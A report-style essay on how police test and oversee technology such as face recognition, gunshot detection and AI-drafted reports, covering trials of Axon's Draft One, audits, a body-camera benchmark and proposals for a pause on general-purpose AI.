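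The College of Policing advises against judging a tool by overall accuracy when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose a force has records on 10,000 people, of whom 100 will commit a serious violent offense. A tool that flags nobody is 99% accurate but finds none of the offenders. A second tool flags 200 people, including 50 of the offenders. It is only 98% accurate because it wrongly flags 150 people and misses 50 offenders. The College recommends measuring precision (also called positive predictive value), which is the share of flagged people who offend, and recall, which is the share of offenders the tool flags. The second tool has a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. The force has to decide what error rates it can accept based on the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

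After these laboratory tests, a small group of users tries the tool on live data. The force must lock the software so it can't change during the trial and make sure the outputs don't affect the public. An ethics body reviews the laboratory results, and the head of information security and the chief constable sign off on any decision to deploy.

A trial in which officers don't act on the tool's results can measure errors at low risk, but it can't show whether the tool helps the police. A force would need a further stage to measure the benefit before deciding to keep the tool.

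This procedure would catch many of the failures described in earlier sections, but the guidance has no penalty for skipping it. The college also admits that a force may be unable to correct bias in a vendor's product because it doesn't have access to the code. The force could still change the settings or refuse to buy the product.

In the United States, under the Council on Criminal Justice's framework, an agency should decide how much improvement would justify the cost before it looks at a product. It should then rate the tool's risk and potential benefit as low or substantial. Any tool that influences stops or arrests counts as substantial risk. If independent research or pilots support the benefit, the agency can proceed with extra safeguards and written approval from its head. If the evidence is weak, it should generally avoid the tool.

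The rating depends on what the agency wants the tool to do. Gunshot detection influences stops, so it would count as a substantial risk. There is some evidence that it helps officers arrive sooner but little that it reduces shootings, so a city that wants fewer shootings should generally avoid buying it. Writing down the aim first would stop a department from changing it after disappointing results. But the framework is voluntary, and the task force tells users to "take the liberties they need" in adapting it, so a department in a hurry could skip the difficult parts.

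### Contract terms that could require a test

A contract can make a test binding even where the law doesn't. The Council on Criminal Justice wants every contract to include enforceable performance standards, rights over data, fairness requirements, audit provisions and a right to terminate. It also recommends a formal reassessment at least once a year.

Whether these terms work depends on how they are written. New York's ShotSpotter contract had a monthly target, but its formula gave the company credit for false alerts. A performance standard for face search should specify the test images, the match threshold, the maximum rate of false candidates and the share of known people the software must find. The right to audit should let the force, or testers it chooses, run their own pictures through the product and publish the results. If the software is updated often, the force also needs notice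 of each new version and time to test it before the vendor withdraws the old one. The right to terminate should let the force end a multi-year contract early if the product fails the test.

Small departments have little leverage to negotiate such terms. Virginia's approval process helps them by imposing the same minimum on every vendor, so they don't have to negotiate it themselves.

### What audits of police compliance found

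In August 2026, six years after the Bridges ruling, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on its audits of five police forces. It found mixed compliance with data protection law and made 107 recommendations, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The areas for improvement included staff training, record-keeping and the sources of images for retrospective searches. The ICO also told forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias, so at least some forces were evidently not doing enough of the testing that Bridges had made a legal duty.

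The forces accepted all the recommendations fully or in part, which suggests that audits can influence police without a court case. But the ICO would need to return and check that the forces had carried them out, ideally by asking for the test results. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said more forces were introducing live facial recognition without any experience of using it in public. The five audits therefore cover only part of a growing problem.

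Individual audits show that a force can leave work unfinished for years. Leicestershire Police began trialing retrospective face searches in 2015. In 2026, the ICO still had to recommend that the force describe its use of the national database in its facial recognition policy, but the force received a "reasonable" assurance rating.

A data protection rating is also weak evidence of how well a tool works. In November 2025, auditors gave Essex Police a "reasonable" rating for live facial recognition, when the force had already paused its deployments over possible bias. The auditors were checking how the force governed personal data, and Essex had recorded the risk and reported it to senior staff. That is good governance, but a buyer could easily misread the rating as approval of the software.

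The ICO can go beyond recommendations and sometimes does. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for sharing information about retail crime. That case concerned a data leak, and Britain has had no comparable public penalty for failing to measure a tool's error rates. Such a case would be harder to prove because no law specifies an acceptable rate.

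American audits have also found required documents with little substance. New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy on each surveillance technology, and the police department's inspector general checks compliance. In a 2022 review, the inspector general found that the department had grouped different technologies under single policies and used general language that gave the public little information about each one. The department could meet much of the law's wording that way. An ordinance that required error rates for each named product would be harder to satisfy with general statements.

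### Ways around the rules

A ban or testing rule that applies to one police agency doesn't stop it from asking another agency to run a face recognition search. In May 2024, the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, cities that had restricted the technology, had asked other departments to run searches for them. Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighboring force after the city's 2020 ban. A city can close this gap by banning the use of search results as well as the software, but it also has to check case files to find violations, because its purchasing records won't show the searches.

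Private systems create a similar problem. A New Orleans ordinance limited police use of face recognition to searches for suspects in particular violent crimes, but a nonprofit group ran its own network of live face recognition cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, after they had been running for about two years, to review whether they complied with the ordinance. Officers can also act on a private match without any such arrangement, as they did in the Reno casino case described earlier.

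Other gaps come from how a rule defines what it covers. A department may treat a long deployment as a pilot, a new feature as part of an old product, or a match as a lead with no legal effect. There was a subtler gap in Essex's first impact assessment, which cited a genuine independent test of the wrong software. A regulator could catch this mistake quickly if every assessment had to state the product version, the threshold and the date of the test.

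### Small agencies and shared testing

The strongest practical objection to mandatory testing is that most American departments have fewer than 100 officers and no data scientists. A good operational test needs volunteers, staff time and someone who understands the statistics. If every department has to run its own test, many will test badly or give up a tool that might have helped them.

Sharing the work would also produce more precise estimates of how often the software fails. Suppose a small department runs 100 searches from closed cases and the software misses the right person in five. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If ten departments with the same product and similar images pool their results and find 50 misses in 1,000 searches, the plausible range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. A department with unusually poor cameras could still have a much higher miss rate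 than the pooled figure, so each department would need to compare its own results with the average.

Some central bodies already test AI tools, review results or give advice for many police agencies. One National Physical Laboratory test can serve every British force that uses the same software, and a state office in Virginia checks benchmark results for all the state's police. A panel of evaluation specialists at the College of Policing advises forces on their testing plans. In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice asks whether states, regions or professional associations should provide central reviews, lists of approved vendors or pooled technical help. It has not decided who should run these services or pay for them.

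A shared test solves the problem of cost, but police can still disregard bad results. The Cognitec test was national, independent and careful, but police chiefs still went back to the less fair setting. A shared testing body would have more effect if it published its findings directly and could withdraw approval from a product or a setting, as Virginia's purchasing office can withhold approval from an algorithm.

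Even the smallest department still has to know which version of a tool it is running, train the people who review the results and keep records of mistakes. Under the task force's framework, an agency should pause if it lacks the capacity to adopt a tool properly and has no plan to fix that. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about cost, because a department without the money to count a tool's errors can't investigate them before it arrests someone either.

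## Whether the record carries over to general-purpose AI

Police now also use AI tools that produce writing instead of a match, an alert or a score. Most of these tools run on a large language model, which can draft a report, summarize a case file or answer a question, depending on its instructions. Departments have repeated some of the failures described so far by adopting these tools based on vendors' figures and relying mainly on a person to catch mistakes. A written account is harder to test than a face match because it can mislead in more ways, but researchers have begun to measure parts of it.

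### From body-camera audio to a police report

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Hundreds of US departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports*, by the criminologists Fradella and White (2026). Software first turns the camera's audio into a transcript. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. A language model then writes a narrative from the transcript and those details, and the officer edits and approves it.

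The draft is based only on audio, so it leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. Departments can train officers to describe aloud what they see and do. Axon says the product also has features to keep officers attentive, including gaps they must fill in and deliberate errors they must correct.

Errors in these reports matter because nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, and the police report is often the main account of what happened. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) adds that reports influence decisions about probable cause and pretrial detention. An error in a report could therefore affect a case without anyone questioning the officer about it in court.

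Police could use the same kind of model that writes reports to summarize intelligence, sort incoming reports or look for patterns across case files. In the British workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues, one of three groups rated AI summaries of reports as low risk and the other two as medium. Three of five groups called it unacceptable for AI to advise on whether to continue an investigation. A force could go from summarizing reports to advising on investigations just by changing the model's instructions.

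Some departments also analyze body-camera recordings to review officers' behavior. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) mentions an audio-analysis system that two American departments used routinely without anyone assessing its accuracy. Mustafa and Husain know of no published evaluation, before their own, of a model that analyzes the video itself.

### Whether Draft One saves time

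Axon advertised Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said it cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* says the figure came from officers' own estimates. According to KQED, reports in the same department took eight minutes with the software and 23 without it, a saving of 65%.

Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, tested the claim before fully adopting the tool. For *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They published their plan in advance and used the department's records system to measure how long officers took from opening to submitting each of 755 reports.

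In the trial, officers with Draft One did not differ significantly from those without it in the time they took to write reports. In the analysis least affected by a few extremely long reports, they took about 2% less time, with a margin of error from 20% less to 20% more. Among reports that took under four hours, they were about two minutes slower, give or take eight minutes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also showed no significant change. The trial therefore rules out a saving anywhere near 82%, but not one of 10%.

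Draft One speeds up only part of writing a report. Officers also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of evidence, and many already used templates for common offenses. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that officers with Draft One spent a lot of time removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding facts. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, said, "It was just easier to type the report themselves." The Fort Collins comparison may have timed only the narrative, or officers may have chosen the software for simpler incidents.

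One department's experience in 2024 can't settle the matter for every department or later version, but other results point the same way. The ACLU quotes Ian Adams, who led the Manchester study, on a trial in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One free for 90 days and decided not to go ahead for the time being, partly because officers spent much of the time they saved checking the drafts, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). Anchorage used its trial as a real test, unlike many of the pilots described earlier.

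Techdirt, summarizing a Forbes investigation, reports that in seven months of testing in Lafayette, Axon's newer Form One produced wrong names and license plates and made forms slower to complete. Axon replied that the department had early access to an unfinished tool, according to Techdirt. That is a fair defense of the product, but it also gives departments good reason to check whether a tool is finished before they buy it.

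### Whether the drafts are accurate

In Axon's own test of quality, 24 outside experts each reviewed ten narratives without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write. According to Adams and colleagues, Axon found that the Draft One narratives had better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), by the developers of a report-drafting system, gives similar results for 113 pairs of reports. A report can score well on all five qualities and still describe something that didn't happen.

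A later independent study by Adams et al. examined accuracy directly. In it, 92 senior officers evaluated 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of them written with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports had been written with AI. They found no difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They approved about 22% of each kind.

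The accuracy result is suggestive but not conclusive. Its p-value was 0.038, and the reviewers rated several qualities, so one p-value that low could easily arise by chance. The AI reports scored lower on every quality, but a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced officer, not how many false statements it contained.

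The approval rates are more worrying for anyone relying on supervisors to review reports. The supervisors rated the AI reports as less complete, which is consistent with the tool being unable to see the video, but approved them just as often.

Individual mistakes show what supervisors need to catch. In an Australian test on a past case, Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the recording, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that". An officer found the error by comparing the draft with the footage. Any department could run this kind of test on closed cases before buying the tool.

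In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the AI-drafted report described the officer turning into a frog. The department kept using AI and added more review, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The article points out that an absurd error like this is relatively safe because anyone would notice it. A reviewer could more easily miss a change from "reached toward his waistband" to "reached into his waistband."

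Some errors begin in the transcript. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that speech recognition worked well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed important details in chaotic scenes. The ACLU (2024) warns that the language model can then invent facts. Chaotic scenes are also the ones where people are likely to dispute what police did, so a trial that uses mostly quiet calls would make the tool look safer than it is.

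### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police used AI without any of these checks. The force supported banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. Its intelligence included a claim about an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, generated the false claim.

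The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told Parliament that the force didn't use AI and that the error came from a Google search. According to the Spectator's Steerpike column, he later corrected this in a letter, saying he had honestly believed it based on what staff had said. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a staff member and Guildford, who had by then left the post. The investigation does not in itself mean that any of them did anything wrong.

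The error was easy to catch, because anyone could have looked up West Ham's past fixtures. But the force's leadership evidently didn't know that staff had used the tool. American agencies had the same problem with face searches, when officers signed up for free trials without telling their superiors. Unreported use is harder to prevent with Copilot, because an assistant built into office software doesn't look like a police purchase.

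In June 2026 police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that a senior Derbyshire detective was under investigation for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, the detective used Copilot for a purpose the force had neither tested nor approved.

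### Laws on AI drafts

Utah was the first American state to regulate AI-written police reports. California followed in October 2025 with SB 524, which requires departments to mark such reports and keep an audit trail, according to Ferguson. The law also requires them to keep the first AI draft as long as they keep the final report.

Keeping the AI's draft matters because the final report doesn't show which words came from the software. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, edit it and then transfer it to the records system, according to Westword. When the digital rights group EFF investigated Axon's Draft One, the product did not save the original draft. Axon compared this to using a word processor, where it said nobody expects an officer to save every revision. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor is the only author, while a Draft One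 report is written by both the officer and Axon's software.

EFF has the better argument, and keeping the drafts would help departments as well as defendants. A department could take 300 reports at random, compare each draft and final version with the recording, and count the false statements in both. This would show how many mistakes the software makes and how many of them officers remove. Without the drafts, the department could count only the errors left in the final reports.

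A label by itself does much less, because it doesn't require the department to have measured anything. It does give a defense lawyer a reason to look more closely at the recording.

### Relins and Birks's case for a pause

Relins and Birks, of the University of Leeds, argue that the usual ways of making AI safe depend on each tool having one defined task.

Accuracy is harder to measure for a summary than for a face search. A face search either finds the right person or doesn't, so testers can count its errors. A summary has no single correct version, and one that contains only true statements can still mislead by leaving out evidence, stressing the wrong detail or drawing a bad inference. A good result on one kind of summary is also weak evidence about another, because what counts as a good summary changes with the case and the reader.

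Bias is harder to measure for a similar reason. A tester can compare a face search's false match rates for two groups, but a language model might describe one group's behavior as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and no error rate would capture that difference. Relins and Birks cite research in which models passed direct tests for prejudice but still associated race with criminality in indirect ones.

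Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this. It can give a clear, reasonable account of its reasoning, but experiments show that such accounts often leave out what determined the answer. An officer who finds the explanation convincing may trust a wrong conclusion more.

A human reviewer checking a face match can use outside facts, such as an alibi. But to find what is missing from a summary of 200 documents, a reviewer has to read all 200, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that police cannot have both the full time saving and proper oversight.

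They recommend that police prefer a single-purpose tool where one would do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI. The pause would cover any product built on a general-purpose model, even one sold for a narrow purpose, such as Draft One. It would end for a given use once there were evaluation methods designed for that policing task and enough findings to show how the models behave in it. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient and could demand new tests or suspend a tool when its model changed.

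The argument about review fits the evidence from Manchester and Anchorage, where checking used up much of the time that drafting saved. But the officer who writes a report was at the scene and can often spot a false statement from memory. Checking a statement in the draft is also much quicker than finding one that is missing, especially if the software links each statement to a moment in the recording. Relins and Birks are therefore most persuasive about omissions and about reviewers who weren't at the scene, such as supervisors and prosecutors.

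Relins and Birks are right that nobody can quantify accuracy over unlimited outputs, but this matters less than it sounds. A police force needs to know how often a particular product invents a threat, omits a use of force or attributes a statement to the wrong person, not one error rate for everything a model might write. Relins and Birks accept that task-specific evaluation is achievable, so their argument is in effect that police should do it before deploying a tool.

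The case for a pause is quite strong for report writing, because police lose little by waiting for a tool that hasn't been shown to save time. The condition for ending the pause is weaker, because requiring "sufficient" evidence doesn't set a pass mark. Without one, the regulator would face the same pressure to approve a useful tool that police chiefs faced over the national face search.

### The body-camera benchmark

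Mustafa and Husain's benchmark, published in November 2026, gives a good indication of how much of this work researchers can already measure. They collected 27 publicly released recordings from British body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. AI models labelled what happened using 16 types of event, such as handcuffing, Taser use, and stop and search, and two people corrected the labels.

Each system under test had to list the events it found, with start and end times, and transcribe the speech, labeling each line as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The researchers measured word errors, which are mistakes in the transcript, and an event score out of 100, which rises when a system finds real events and falls when it reports wrong ones. They also measured unsupported events, which the recording doesn't clearly back up, and misattributed lines, which have the wrong speaker or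 no matching line in the transcript.

| System | Word errors | Event score | Unsupported events | Misattributed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own pipeline | 5.7% | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

Even the leading system left about one event in seven unsupported and attributed more than a quarter of the lines to the wrong speaker. Its transcript had few wrong words, so a department that tested only transcription would have missed these more dangerous errors. If a report attributes "I'll kill you" to the wrong person, for example, the case changes completely even though the words are correct.

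The percentages are rough. The recordings came from public releases, mostly by news outlets, and overrepresent serious incidents, so routine footage might be easier. The researchers ran each system only once and used the same recordings to help design their prompts. They also counted partly supported and uncertain events as unsupported, so not all of the 13.6% was invented. Their system beat Gemini by less than one percentage point on that measure, which is too little to show which is better with so small a set of recordings.

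The results in difficult conditions are more useful to a police buyer. In three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, the event scores fell to between 38 and 50. As with face searches, a force that wanted to use such a system at protests would need to test it on protest footage.

The benchmark addresses part of the first step in Relins and Birks's argument. Once the researchers had fixed a list of events, they could count both inventions and omissions. They could not measure whether a summary was fair, and they did not compare results for people of different races or test whether a reviewer would catch the errors. Mustafa and Husain conclude that a person should verify every output before it enters a record, but admit that this may move the work from watching footage to checking claims. Police have not used the system.

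### A knife-matching tool in use

The same paper describes KnifeHunter, a tool that police do use. An officer uploads a photograph of a seized knife, and the tool searches a catalog of 543 types and returns the closest matches, with details such as the maker, the blade length and whether the knife could be an offensive weapon under British law. Forces across the UK have used it, including in two rounds of a national campaign against knife crime.

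KnifeHunter does one defined task with a clear right answer, so it should be easy to test. In the laboratory, with about 125,000 images added to make the search harder, it scored 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones. The score reflects how close to the top of the results pictures of the right knife rank, not the share of searches that succeed. Many of the hard photographs came from real investigations, so the lower score is probably the better guide to police work.

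Nobody has measured how accurate the knife-identification tool is in the field. The laboratory test also didn't cover knives missing from the catalog, which is like searching for a face that isn't in the gallery. The risk is lower than with faces, because an analyst can hold the knife next to the catalog picture, and a wrong match doesn't identify a suspect. The police could find the error rate cheaply by having an expert independently identify a few hundred seized knives.

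This weakens one part of Relins and Birks's contrast. Single-purpose tools are easier to test, but police don't necessarily test them in use. Preferring such tools would help only if somebody also required that testing.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

More capable models will probably make fewer mistakes. In the body-camera benchmark, the best system produced fewer than half as many unsupported events as the weakest, and newer models may do better still. Language models can also be accurate on a well-defined legal task. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained one on 41,332 police stops that attorneys had reviewed, and it identified illegal stops from the officers' written accounts with 88% accuracy. A department could use a model like that to find stops to review more closely. But the model relies only on the written account, so it would miss an illegal stop that the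 report made sound legal.

A tool that makes fewer errors in its drafts doesn't necessarily make the final record much more accurate. Suppose a tool puts a false statement in 100 of every 1,000 reports, and officers catch 80% of them because mistakes are common and often obvious, which leaves 20. A better tool puts a false statement in only 20 of every 1,000 reports, but officers catch just 20% of them because they have come to trust the tool and the remaining errors are subtle, which leaves 16. The numbers are invented, but they show why a department has to measure errors in the reports that officers sign as well as in the drafts.

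Models can also help test each other. Mustafa and Husain used a separate AI model to check whether each reported event appeared in the recording. Its results matched those of human reviewers on 96 of 100 events. This could make testing affordable for departments that can't pay people to watch thousands of hours of video.

The judge performed worst on the category with the fewest test examples, events that humans considered unsupported. It wrongly accepted one of the 25, and with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as one in five. The judge and the model it checks may also make the same mistake, such as mishearing the same shouted word. Police would need people to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including ones where it found no problem.

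AI may also help with research on police behavior. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared AI ratings of police encounters with those of trained observers. Each of the five AI measures agreed to some extent with at least one observer measure, but several observer measures had no apparent relation to any AI measure. A department that relied on the AI ratings alone would have missed what those observer measures captured.

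### Earlier failures, and new ones

Three earlier failures will probably recur because they come from how police buy and use tools, whatever the technology. Vendors will advertise figures from favorable conditions, as Axon did with officers' estimates of time saved. Staff will use tools their superiors don't know about. Forces will be reluctant to give up a popular tool after a bad result, as they were when police chiefs reversed the stricter face-search threshold. Better models could make this last problem worse, because police would find it harder to give up a tool that helps with every part of the job.

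Human review will probably also remain unreliable. Research on face matching found that people accept different answers when they know the computer's, and a fluent report gives an officer more to agree with than a similarity score does. Draft One's deliberate errors could help measure how reliable review is if departments recorded how often officers miss them. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, because an officer who catches an obvious mistake may still overlook a plausible one.

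AI-written police reports should be easier to test than gunshot detection or facial recognition in one important respect, because body-camera reports come with a recording of the incident. A city has no complete record of gunfire, and police often can't confirm who was in a security camera still. Body-camera footage may not show everything, but it is enough to establish whether someone made a threat or an officer gave a warning. Departments therefore can't cite a lack of evidence as a reason for not checking their AI reports against the footage.

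General-purpose AI adds a new problem because its errors can spread into the records police use to judge other tools. Officers' reports help determine whether a gunshot alert was real, whether a stop was lawful and which crimes go into a forecast. If AI drafts those reports, its mistakes could make another tool look more or less accurate than it is. Nobody has shown this happening on a large scale, but a department could limit the risk by marking AI-drafted reports in its database and checking a sample before using them in an evaluation.

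The tool may also change after a department has accepted it. A force usually has to install a new face search algorithm itself, but a vendor can switch the language model behind an online service without the police doing anything. The 2024 Manchester trial tested a version of Draft One that used GPT-4, so neither Axon nor the product's critics can assume the result holds for a version with a different model.

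After every update, a department could test the tool on a fixed set of recordings from closed cases, each with a list of the facts that a correct report must include. The set should include noisy incidents and cases where people gave conflicting accounts. A small set would catch only large changes. If a new version makes no serious errors in 100 test reports, its true error rate could still be about 3%.
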